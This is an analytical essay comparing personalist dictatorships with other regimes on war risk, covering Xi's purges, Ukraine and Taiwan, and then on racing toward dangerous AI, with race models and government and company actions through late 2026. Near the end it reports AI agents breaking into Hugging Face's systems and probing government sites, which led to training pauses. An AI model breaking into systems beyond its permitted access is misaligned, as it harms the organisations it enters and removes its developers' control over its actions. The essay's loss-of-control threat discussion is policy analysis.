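Weeks coded China after Mao as a machine, meaning that party colleagues could remove the leader, but her data stop in 1999. In 2012 Xi became general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Xi's two more powerful posts never had a formal term limit, so the change mattered mainly as a sign that he intended to stay. In October 2022 he began a third term as party leader and filled the party's top body with allies.

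Xi then removed most of the military leadership. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) gives the dates. The party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, in June 2024, and He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, its political chief, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, China's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the Politburo approved their expulsion on 21 September. Of the seven men on the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in political and disciplinary work, are left.

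The removals go far below the commission. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from a Washington think tank, counts 36 senior officers officially expelled or dismissed since 2022, and up to 101 including those who have disappeared from view. The losses affect about 52 per cent of the 176 most senior positions. On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee, the party body of more than 370 people that formally chooses the leadership, confirmed 33 expulsions. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which relays BBC reporting, counts 51 members expelled in Xi's third term, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full and 117 alternate members as attending, or 279 in all. The July 2024 session had 364.

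Several scholars now classify China under Xi as a personalist dictatorship. In 2018 Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright thought it was too early to do so, writing in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* that Xi had "not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship". They argued that loyalty to him already decided who got high office, but that he had risen through an established party and had no armed force of his own like Putin's National Guard. Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, now lists China among personalist dictatorships in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, and dates its period of party rule from Mao's death until Xi gathered power. Blattman and colleagues write that Putin and Xi have both systematically removed institutional checks, though they add that Russia was never as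 institutionalised as China.

Weeks's eight questions give a similar result. The 2018 description supports yes answers to three of them, on access to office, the choice of the Politburo and control of the security forces, for a score of 0.375. A coder who counted the life sentence that a military court gave General Guo Boxiong in 2016 as a purge would add a fourth. By late 2026 the answer on purges is clearly yes. The answers on the military hierarchy, the officers' exclusion from decisions and the Politburo as a rubber stamp are arguable. The answer on an heir from the ruler's family is no, since Xi has no obvious successor. China therefore gets between four and seven yes answers, a score of 0.5 to 0.875, which is on or above Weeks's dividing line. This scoring is rough, and Geddes's typology would probably still class China as a party regime.

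Purges alone are weak evidence of personal rule. In the CSIS collection, John Culver, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, describes a comparable upheaval after the Tiananmen massacre. Between 1989 and 1992 the leadership replaced six of seven regional commanders and cut the commission from ten members to four, while two factions fought over the army. Yet a decade later the party changed its leader on schedule. Under Weeks's theory, the important question is whether Xi's colleagues could remove him, and nobody has seen them try. The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027, and most observers expect him to take a fourth term.

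### The invasion of Ukraine as a test

Scholars had applied the research on personalist regimes to Russia long before 2022. In *Putin's Peers*, an essay from about 2010, Goemans described Russia as arguably a personalist dictatorship "to some degree" and warned that war in the region was becoming more likely. Seven personalist regimes lay close to Russia, and most had ethnic Russian minorities whom a new ruler might mistreat. He expected conflict to arise from these countries' domestic politics and cautioned against attributing it to a Russian wish to control the old empire. He was right that the region was dangerous but mostly wrong about the cause. Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and Ukraine had an elected government and was not one of the seven.

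Putin also fits Goemans's statistics badly. Goemans compared countries with themselves over time and found that leaders became less likely to enter conflicts as they aged. He also found that the extra risk from personalist rulers was greatest when they had come to power irregularly and were early in their tenure, though he did not think this result was robust. In February 2022 Putin was 69 and had dominated Russia for 22 years, and he had come to power by regular means, as acting president when Yeltsin resigned at the end of 1999. Valenzuela Correa and Smith's finding that autocrats enter more disputes the longer they rule fits him much better.

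Weeks's theory broadly fits Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It predicts that a ruler without a domestic audience will start wars that others would avoid, do worse in them and keep his office anyway. Putin's army failed to take Kyiv and retreated from the area within six weeks. He stayed in power, even after the Wagner mercenary company mutinied in June 2023 and marched towards Moscow. But the theory does not predict when such a ruler will attack. A forecaster in 2021 who knew only that Russia was personalist would have put the chance of a full invasion that year at perhaps one or two per cent. American officials predicted the attack because they could see well over 100,000 troops gathering near the border.

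The public still doesn't know who took part in the decision to invade Ukraine, though press accounts describe a handful of security officials. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Putin had the members of his Security Council say on television whether Russia should recognise two separatist regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered under questioning and then endorsed annexing the regions, and Putin told him they were not discussing that. A few of those present suggested giving negotiations one more chance, but nobody opposed Putin. As in Baghdad in September 1980, the meeting came too late to change much, though the Iraqi officials were franker about the risks, perhaps because their meeting wasn't televised.

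Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, told Science Norway that Putin expected an easy victory because the FSB and other intelligence services had given him inaccurate information. The scholar in the Pennsylvania interview adds that generals had been stealing money and exaggerating the number of trained troops and the state of their equipment. Both accounts fit the argument that advisers withhold bad news. But many Western officials and analysts, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also thought Kyiv could fall within days. Fear may have made the Russian error worse, but part of it was a misjudgment of Ukraine that people in free countries also made.

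At least three other explanations fit the invasion about as well as personal rule does.

- Putin may have needed a popular success. The same Pennsylvania interview argues that corruption had left the economy stagnant and that he turned to nationalism, and to a short victorious war, to justify his rule. This would be a kind of gambling for resurrection. The difficulty is that he seemed secure, since independent polls in late 2021 still put his approval above 60 per cent.
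- He may have believed that Russia was losing Ukraine for good. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and that December his government demanded an end to NATO's expansion. A collective leadership in Moscow might have felt much the same. The Politburo that removed Khrushchev sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and Weeks codes that regime as a machine.
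- He may have learned from Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014 with few casualties and at a price in sanctions that it could bear. Any leader might have drawn the wrong lesson from that.

A single war is weak evidence about whether personal rule makes a country more likely to start wars. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that personal rule doubles a country's chance of starting a war and that it makes no difference. An invasion by a personalist ruler is twice as likely on the first view, so seeing one should raise her confidence in that view from 50 to about 67 per cent. The increase should be smaller if she chose to look at Russia because it had invaded another country.

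### Forecasts for Taiwan

Most analysts agree that Xi now dominates the army. They disagree about what this means for Taiwan, and much of the disagreement is about timing.

GIS Reports' *Xi's power consolidation and military calculus* applies the research most directly. It argues that personalist regimes start more wars and that the purges therefore make an attack more likely, at least temporarily. Swanström, Chen and Descamps reach a similar conclusion in *The Zhang Youxia Purge and Taiwan's Security*, because they expect the purges to destroy institutional knowledge and the replacement officers to favour loyalty and assertiveness over caution.

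The CSIS contributors mostly think that a large attack has become less likely in the near term, because the army would struggle to carry it out. Taylor Fravel of MIT notes that the pool of officers eligible for the top commands has shrunk by more than a third, and that officers usually serve three to five years in a grade before promotion. Bonny Lin of CSIS notes that in 2024 the army began large drills around Taiwan within three or four days of Taiwanese actions that Beijing objected to. In 2025, when the command responsible for Taiwan had no commander for nine months, the response took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April drill was also smaller and badly organised. Xi appointed a new commander on 22 December, and a week later the command held a larger, well-planned exercise, which suggests that some of the damage is quick to repair.

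Xi could blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in the same collection that a failed invasion would be a disaster that Xi could not present as a success. A blockade would be relatively easy, the army has practised it since 2022, and Xi could call it off and claim to have punished Taiwan. The purges may therefore do little to discourage a blockade even if they discourage an invasion. Christensen also notes that Xi's reported instruction for the army to be ready by 2027 concerned its capabilities and was not a date for war.

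The outlook for the 2030s is worse. Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University in Washington expects Xi to promote younger officers who are better educated, more confident and better equipped than the men they replace. They may also be less able to argue with him. On this view, disruption would lower the risk for a few years, but a stronger army with more obedient generals would raise it afterwards. GIS Reports instead forecasts the extra danger now. Its forecast relies on the average behaviour of personalist rulers, which mainly reflects their willingness to fight, while Wuthnow also considers the army's ability to fight.

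Xi's conduct depends heavily on the advice he receives. The Strategist, an Australian publication, credits him with managing escalation carefully over Taiwan and on the Indian border, and says senior commanders such as Zhang Youxia almost certainly helped. The Cipher Brief's *China's Stunning Military Purge and What It Means for Taiwan* reports that experts saw Zhang as willing to give Xi unwelcome assessments. If so, Xi's past caution is a poor guide to his future conduct, because it depended partly on a man he has now removed. Christensen argues that if Xi arrested his generals because they doubted the army could be ready by 2027, their successors will report only good news. But a ruler who replaces most of his high command because he thinks it has failed is not yet overconfident about his army. Misinformation would become a problem later, once he believes he has fixed the army.

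### How far regime type moves a forecast

None of the CSIS contributors gives a probability, but we can estimate how much Xi's dominance should change it. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979. A common rule for events that haven't happened lately is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divide. With no such wars in 47 years, that gives 1/49, or about 2 per cent a year for a war of any kind. An attack on Taiwan is only one possible war, so we can assume that a collectively led China would have a 1 per cent chance of attacking it in any year.

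The odds are then 1 to 99. Weeks's smaller odds ratio for personalist rulers, about 1.3, makes them 1.3 to 99, or a probability of 1.3 per cent. Her largest, 2.9, raises the probability to 2.8 per cent. The table extends this to five years and adds a lower and a higher starting point for comparison.

| Yearly chance under a collective leadership | Over five years | With an odds ratio of 1.3 | With an odds ratio of 2.9 |
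| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 34.9% |

The starting estimate affects the forecast more than the smaller ratio does, and about as much as the larger one. Raising it from 1 to 3 per cent a year because of Taiwanese politics or American policy changes the forecast more than a switch to a personalist leader would.

The 2.9 is also too high for this purpose because it compares military strongmen with democracies, whereas Xi is a civilian and the alternative to him is a party leadership. Weeks's estimates for bosses and machines imply a ratio of about 1.95, which raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent a year to 1.9 per cent, or 9.3 per cent over five years. If disarray in the high command halves that chance for the next two years, the yearly figure falls back to about 1 per cent for those years. All of these ratios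 come from militarized disputes, most of which were far smaller than an invasion, so it is an assumption that they apply here.

The same ratios matter much more in a crisis. Suppose satellites would show a large military build-up opposite Taiwan in 60 per cent of years when China attacked and 2 per cent of years when it didn't. Seeing one would multiply the odds of an attack by 30. The 1 per cent chance would become 23 per cent under a collective leadership and, under personal rule, 28 per cent with the ratio of 1.3 or 47 per cent with 2.9. Personal rule adds less than two percentage points to the risk in a quiet year but could add more than 20 during a build-up. The effect would be smaller if personalist rulers also bluff more often, since a build-up would then be a less reliable sign of war.

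### The spread of personalist leaders

Erica Frantz thinks the danger extends well beyond Russia and China. In November 2025 she told Gultasli, in *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, that the spread of personalist leaders is preparing the way for more volatile and unpredictable conflict. Drawing on research on audience costs, she argues that adversaries can't tell which of an unconstrained leader's red lines are real, so either side may go too far by mistake. She includes elected leaders such as Donald Trump, who she argues has turned the Republican Party into a personal vehicle and faces few constraints. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore involve two leaders whose threats are hard to interpret.

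A shift towards personalist rule among autocracies would probably increase the number of disputes they start only modestly. The V-Dem project's 2025 report, as Science Norway describes it, counts 91 autocracies. If personalist regimes start disputes at twice the rate of other autocracies, and their share of all autocracies rises from a third to a half, the total number of disputes started by autocracies would rise by an eighth. If they start disputes at 1.3 times the rate, the total would rise by less than 5 per cent. The increase would matter more if the new personalist rulers governed large, well-armed states, as Putin and Xi do.

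Jessica Chen Weiss, who also ran some of the Chinese opinion experiments, argues that the Communist Party's wish to survive drives China's foreign policy, through its pursuit of sovereignty, security and development. In her account, summarised in *A World Safe for Autocracy* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, this makes China assertive on core issues like Taiwan and flexible on peripheral ones. She isn't answering Frantz directly, but if she is right, a change of leader would alter China's conduct less than Frantz's argument implies. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when Jiang Zemin led the party and Weeks coded the regime as a machine.

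The long-run record also gives some reason to doubt that personal rule makes war more likely. According to *Personalism in Dictatorships*, the average level of personalism in dictatorships rose more or less steadily between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, wars between states became, if anything, rarer. Personal rule may still have made each dictatorship more dangerous, but the effect could have been hidden by the fall in the number of dictatorships after the Cold War and by nuclear weapons, which probably discouraged some wars. Even so, other influences on war were strong enough to outweigh any such effect.

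## Whether the findings apply to racing toward dangerous AI

Racing toward dangerous AI means developing advanced AI faster to get ahead of a rival while accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of a system more capable than its builders. Research on dictators suggests that personalist rulers take more risks than other leaders when they start conflicts and nuclear programmes, so they may also take more risks with AI.

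No published study seems to have tested whether the findings apply to racing toward dangerous AI. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced systems, and nobody has compiled a record of the risks each government has accepted. The closest substitutes are games and informed guesses. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out an AI race. Players tended to portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and in the games China won, they had often reduced the risks as far as they could. This is evidence of how the players imagined China, not of how its officials would act. A forum essay, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, predicts instead that a Chinese lead would mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover. It argues that fewer people in China have studied the danger,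 and that a Chinese lead would probably be so narrow that both sides would race. These reasons have little to do with Xi's power.

Without direct evidence, the argument depends on whether the mechanisms that could explain wars and weapons programmes would also work for AI.

### A catastrophe that reaches the ruler

In the threshold formula, the accountable leader needed a 64 per cent chance of winning before attacking. The unaccountable ruler, who was much less likely to lose office after a defeat, needed only 36 per cent.

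Now suppose the gamble is a race for advanced AI, and success means winning it without a disaster. If a disaster would kill either leader or leave him with nothing to govern, his chance of losing office after a failure is 1. Both leaders then need the same chance of success, (2 + 20)/(10 + 20), or 0.73, which is higher than either would need for a war.

Many possible AI disasters would harm other people first. A cyberattack could shut down hospitals in a dozen countries and leave the ruler safe. The table shows the thresholds if only some disasters would destroy any ruler and leaders keep their original chances of losing office after the rest.

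| Share of disasters that would destroy any ruler | Accountable leader's threshold | Unaccountable ruler's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Rulers act on the share they believe in, so one who thinks that losing control of AI is science fiction will behave as in the top row, even if that belief is wrong.

The formula also gives both leaders the same stake in avoiding a catastrophe, although a leader who cares about his citizens has more to lose than one who cares only about himself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a similar difference in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by assuming that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. They support the assumption with Erik Gartzke's finding that democracies take more care to limit casualties in military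 conflict. But those casualties seldom include the ruler, and the model doesn't separate personalist regimes from other autocracies.

A ruler may also think it dangerous not to race. If he expects to lose 6 units by letting a rival win, the shared threshold falls from 0.73 to 16/30, or 0.53. Personalist rulers may have more reason for this fear than other leaders, since foreign governments have overthrown several of them. Chardell argues that a similar fear led Saddam to invade Kuwait. A ruler's concern for his own survival could therefore make him both cautious about the technology and impatient to have it before his enemies do.

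### Ambition, bad news and missing vetoes

The other mechanisms don't depend on who would punish the ruler, so they apply more easily to AI. An ambitious ruler values winning more. If the prize is worth 20 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.55 (22/40), even for a ruler who expects a disaster to kill him. Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", though he added that he wouldn't want anyone to have a monopoly.

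Bad information could matter more for AI than for war. Foreign analysts can count tanks, but often only the people who test an AI system know how it behaved, and they may disagree about what the results mean. Suppose a ruler will race only if he believes his chance of success is at least 0.73. If frightened subordinates add 20 percentage points to every estimate, he will race when his true chance is as low as 0.53. Iraq's nuclear scientists hid a missed deadline from Saddam in 1987, and a laboratory director could as easily hide a failed safety test. Democratic governments have a milder version of this problem, because they depend on companies for much of what they know about the companies' products.

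A ruler whom nobody can refuse can pour money into AI, but he can also stop a project quickly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share offering of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Xi could presumably halt an AI laboratory as quickly. But Weeks's argument about threats applies to promises too, so other governments would have trouble relying on such a pause. Xi could end it just as easily, and nobody at home could hold him to his promise.

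The motive of regime security applies only partly to racing toward dangerous AI. AI could let a ruler rely less on the soldiers and police who might turn against him, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research showing that AI has already increased surveillance in authoritarian regimes. But cameras and face recognition don't require the most advanced systems, so a ruler can get much of this security without racing.

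### How AI differs from wars and bombs

Heads of government order invasions, but companies make most of the decisions about AI, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Weeks's question about who could remove the leader also applies to companies. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Whether company leaders who are hard to remove take more risks with AI is untested, as it is for dictators.

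People also disagree about how large the danger is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the choice between racing and pausing, puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent, based on expert surveys. A leader who accepted that figure and was sure of beating his rivals would put his chance of success at 85 per cent, and would race under any threshold in the table. Regime type affects the decision only if the leader's estimate of his chance of success falls between the thresholds for the two kinds of ruler, so disagreement about the risk could easily matter more than regime type.

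A politburo can punish a leader for losing a war because the loss is visible. But a laboratory that narrowly avoids an AI disaster may tell nobody, and the worst kind of disaster might leave no politburo to punish anyone. An accountable leader therefore has less to fear from his colleagues over AI than over war, which brings his position closer to that of a ruler whose colleagues cannot punish him.

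There may also be no single decision to judge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the dangers can arise at many stages, including long after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work). One danger is that people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take back control. If a government approves 20 steps, each with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 18 per cent. A politburo that would have refused an 18 per cent gamble might approve every step, so a veto offers less protection than it would before an invasion.

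Very few states can compete in advanced AI. Blattman and colleagues find that where autocracies' economies grow more slowly than democracies', the gap is concentrated in personalist regimes, so the rulers most willing to race may be the least able to. Only the United States and China have companies near the front, and an average across dozens of regimes is a poor guide to what two countries will do.

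*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear proliferation because AI has not clearly succeeded in military use and is a tool for supporting or automating decisions, not a weapon. The first objection will weaken if armies find more uses for AI. The second is more lasting, since a government has to decide to build a bomb, whereas companies would be building AI for paying customers without any government decision.

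### What a race shares with a nuclear programme

A nuclear programme is still a better comparison for AI than war. Nuclear and AI projects both take years, cost a great deal and depend on a small number of specialists whose work few politicians can check. Way and Weeks list three obstacles to a nuclear programme: the money it takes from other uses, foreign condemnation, and domestic groups who think it isn't worth the cost. A leader who needs his supporters' consent must keep it for years to overcome these obstacles, so a ruler who doesn't need it has an advantage. This advantage is smaller for AI where private investors pay, as they do for most American development. It could matter in China if the state took over more of the cost.

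Way and Weeks also note that soldiers, scientists and industries can have their own reasons to want a nuclear programme. AI companies are in a similar position, and they can lobby more openly in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

Governments usually justify both kinds of project by pointing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how the belief that a race with China has already begun took hold in the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a US AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

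The Manhattan Project fits poorly with the claim that personal rule leads to this kind of risk. It is probably the best-known case of a government pressing ahead despite fears of a global catastrophe, and that government was a democracy. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged a delay for more calculations, and some of the team remained worried until after the first test, even though the team had shown that ignition was improbable. Fear of a German bomb drove the haste, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

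Their other example of a dangerous programme is the Soviet effort to build biological weapons, which leaked anthrax over Sverdlovsk in 1979 (the article gives the date as 1982) and killed dozens of people. The Soviet Union was by then a machine, not a personalist regime. The two cases show that a secret project, a feared rival and a few trusted experts can be enough for a state to take such risks without a personalist ruler, though they can't show that personalist rulers are no more reckless than other leaders.

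Democracies misjudge their rivals too. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

### Race models without regimes

Formal models of technology races suggest that competition alone can produce a great deal of risk. The simplest, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.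 A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain equals the loss when

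s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, 1 − s, when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The model does not include a team's type of government. Two democracies that regard each other's success as no better than a disaster would run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, the same as two dictators who felt that way.

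This simple race can include Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumption that some states mind a disaster less. Suppose two states have an enmity of 0.8. A "careful" state values a disaster at 0, and a "careless" one values it at 0.2, as much as it values its rival's success.

| Race | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two careful states | 0.63 and 0.63 | 38% |
| One careful, one careless | 0.59 and 0.56 | 43% |
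| Two careless states | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% |

The careful state cuts its own safety from 0.63 to 0.59 when its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a similar result in their fuller model, where a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. If that is right, a reckless dictatorship would make its democratic rivals more reckless. But this conclusion follows from the assumption, which nobody has tested for AI.

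Hostility can raise the risk of disaster as much as carelessness can. Two careful states whose enmity rises from 0.8 to 1 also face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Better relations between careless states would lower the risk, so governments that can't change a rival's regime may still be able to make a race safer.

The risk of disaster also depends on what competitors know about their own and each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 run a 50 per cent risk if they know nothing about anyone's capability, and a 67 per cent risk if they know their own or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so the better-placed state doesn't always win. They find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless small leads are nearly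 decisive, which they expect late in a race, once the remaining steps are clear.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a state that is behind will wait until it catches up to use the technology if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A capable state that is behind in a bitter rivalry is the one to worry about. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states that fear catastrophe more than defeat can agree to pause if each trusts the other to do the same, and a state that is well ahead and fears catastrophe may pause on its own. If both fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, they race even if they expect catastrophe. In these models, personal rule would matter only if it changed what a ruler fears, how hostile he is or whether others trust him.

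### What governments did up to late 2026

Public statements don't show China and Russia being less cautious than the United States, as we would expect if the argument from dictators applied directly. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed any global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump did admit some danger, calling AI almost entirely good but saying it has some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

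Statements like these are weak evidence of how much risk a leader will accept, because each leader said what suited his country's position. The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose from common rules. China is behind and short of advanced chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed the United States. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since 2023 China has required a security assessment before many generative AI services can reach the public, but the rules address political content at least as much as catastrophe. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

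In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that Xi had accepted "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports his speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

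After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave room for autonomy in smaller ones. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on the technology China needs for AI.

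The dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump must leave office in January 2029. Leaders can easily reach an understanding based on personal rapport when no institutions can object, but without institutions to sustain it, the understanding may not survive a change of leader or mood.

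Russia is the clearest case of personal rule among the three, but none of the leading AI developers is Russian, and sanctions limit the country's access to chips. Putin's remark about ruling the world shows ambition, but his government can act on that ambition mainly by putting existing AI into weapons.

American companies have done more to slow down than any of the three governments. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It paused more work on its most capable models in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that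 it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. No Chinese laboratory seems to have announced a similar pause. Chinese models may have caused fewer problems, or their makers may not have disclosed them.

These pauses were short, and the companies chose them. Competition also limits their willingness to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is close to what the race models predict. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (September 2026) describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

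This record is a poor test of the theory that personal rule makes governments reckless, because both supporters and skeptics could cite it as evidence. A supporter could describe Trump as a leader with unusually few constraints and Xi's appeals as a tactic. A skeptic could point out that the leading developers work in a democracy whose government has mostly told them to go faster.

### Leader-centred parties in democracies

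The first of those arguments depends on research by Erica Frantz and her colleagues on personalist parties, which exist mainly to serve one leader. In the interview with Gultasli, she says the best sign of such a party is that the leader founded it, as Nayib Bukele did in El Salvador. Trump didn't found the Republican Party, but she thinks he took control of it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, as its leading figures, one by one, accepted his false claim to have won the 2020 election. She and her colleagues find that democracy is more likely to erode when such a party backs the leader and has a majority in the legislature. She points to Trump's dismissal of senior officers and appointment of loyalists across the civil service, which resemble the methods of personalist dictators.

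She still considered the United States a democracy in November 2025 because the 2024 election was free and fair, and she said the 2026 midterms would be the real test of whether voters would push back. Republicans lost ground in those elections, according to The Straits Times. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro, who had a similar leadership style, lost his bid for re-election. Voters can therefore still punish an elected leader whose party won't restrain him, but only at fixed intervals, and they may be thinking about prices instead of AI.

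Other scholars think the alarm about democracy is overdone. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little sign of a global decline, and that expert ratings may show one because the experts have become more pessimistic. Kurt Weyland, in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), concluded that populist leaders destroy democracy only where institutions are weak and a crisis or a windfall gives them overwhelming support. He didn't expect this to happen in the United States. Frantz's finding may also partly reflect selection, since leaders can most easily build parties around themselves where the older parties were already failing.

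Even if she is right about democracy, two gaps remain in the link to AI. Weeks's evidence about war comes from dictators, not from elected presidents with obedient parties, and nobody has shown that the result extends from war to technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the related claim, without referring to parties, that American policy has become so focused on military uses of AI that it treats risk as an autocracy would, although a democracy should decide in public how much risk to accept.

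Racing to build dangerous AI could also concentrate power in one leader, as war can. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating and that an American victory would endanger democracy. Whoever controlled the system would have enormous power, and the race's secrecy and speed would make it hard for voters to hold them accountable. A president might face far fewer constraints by the end of the race than at the start.
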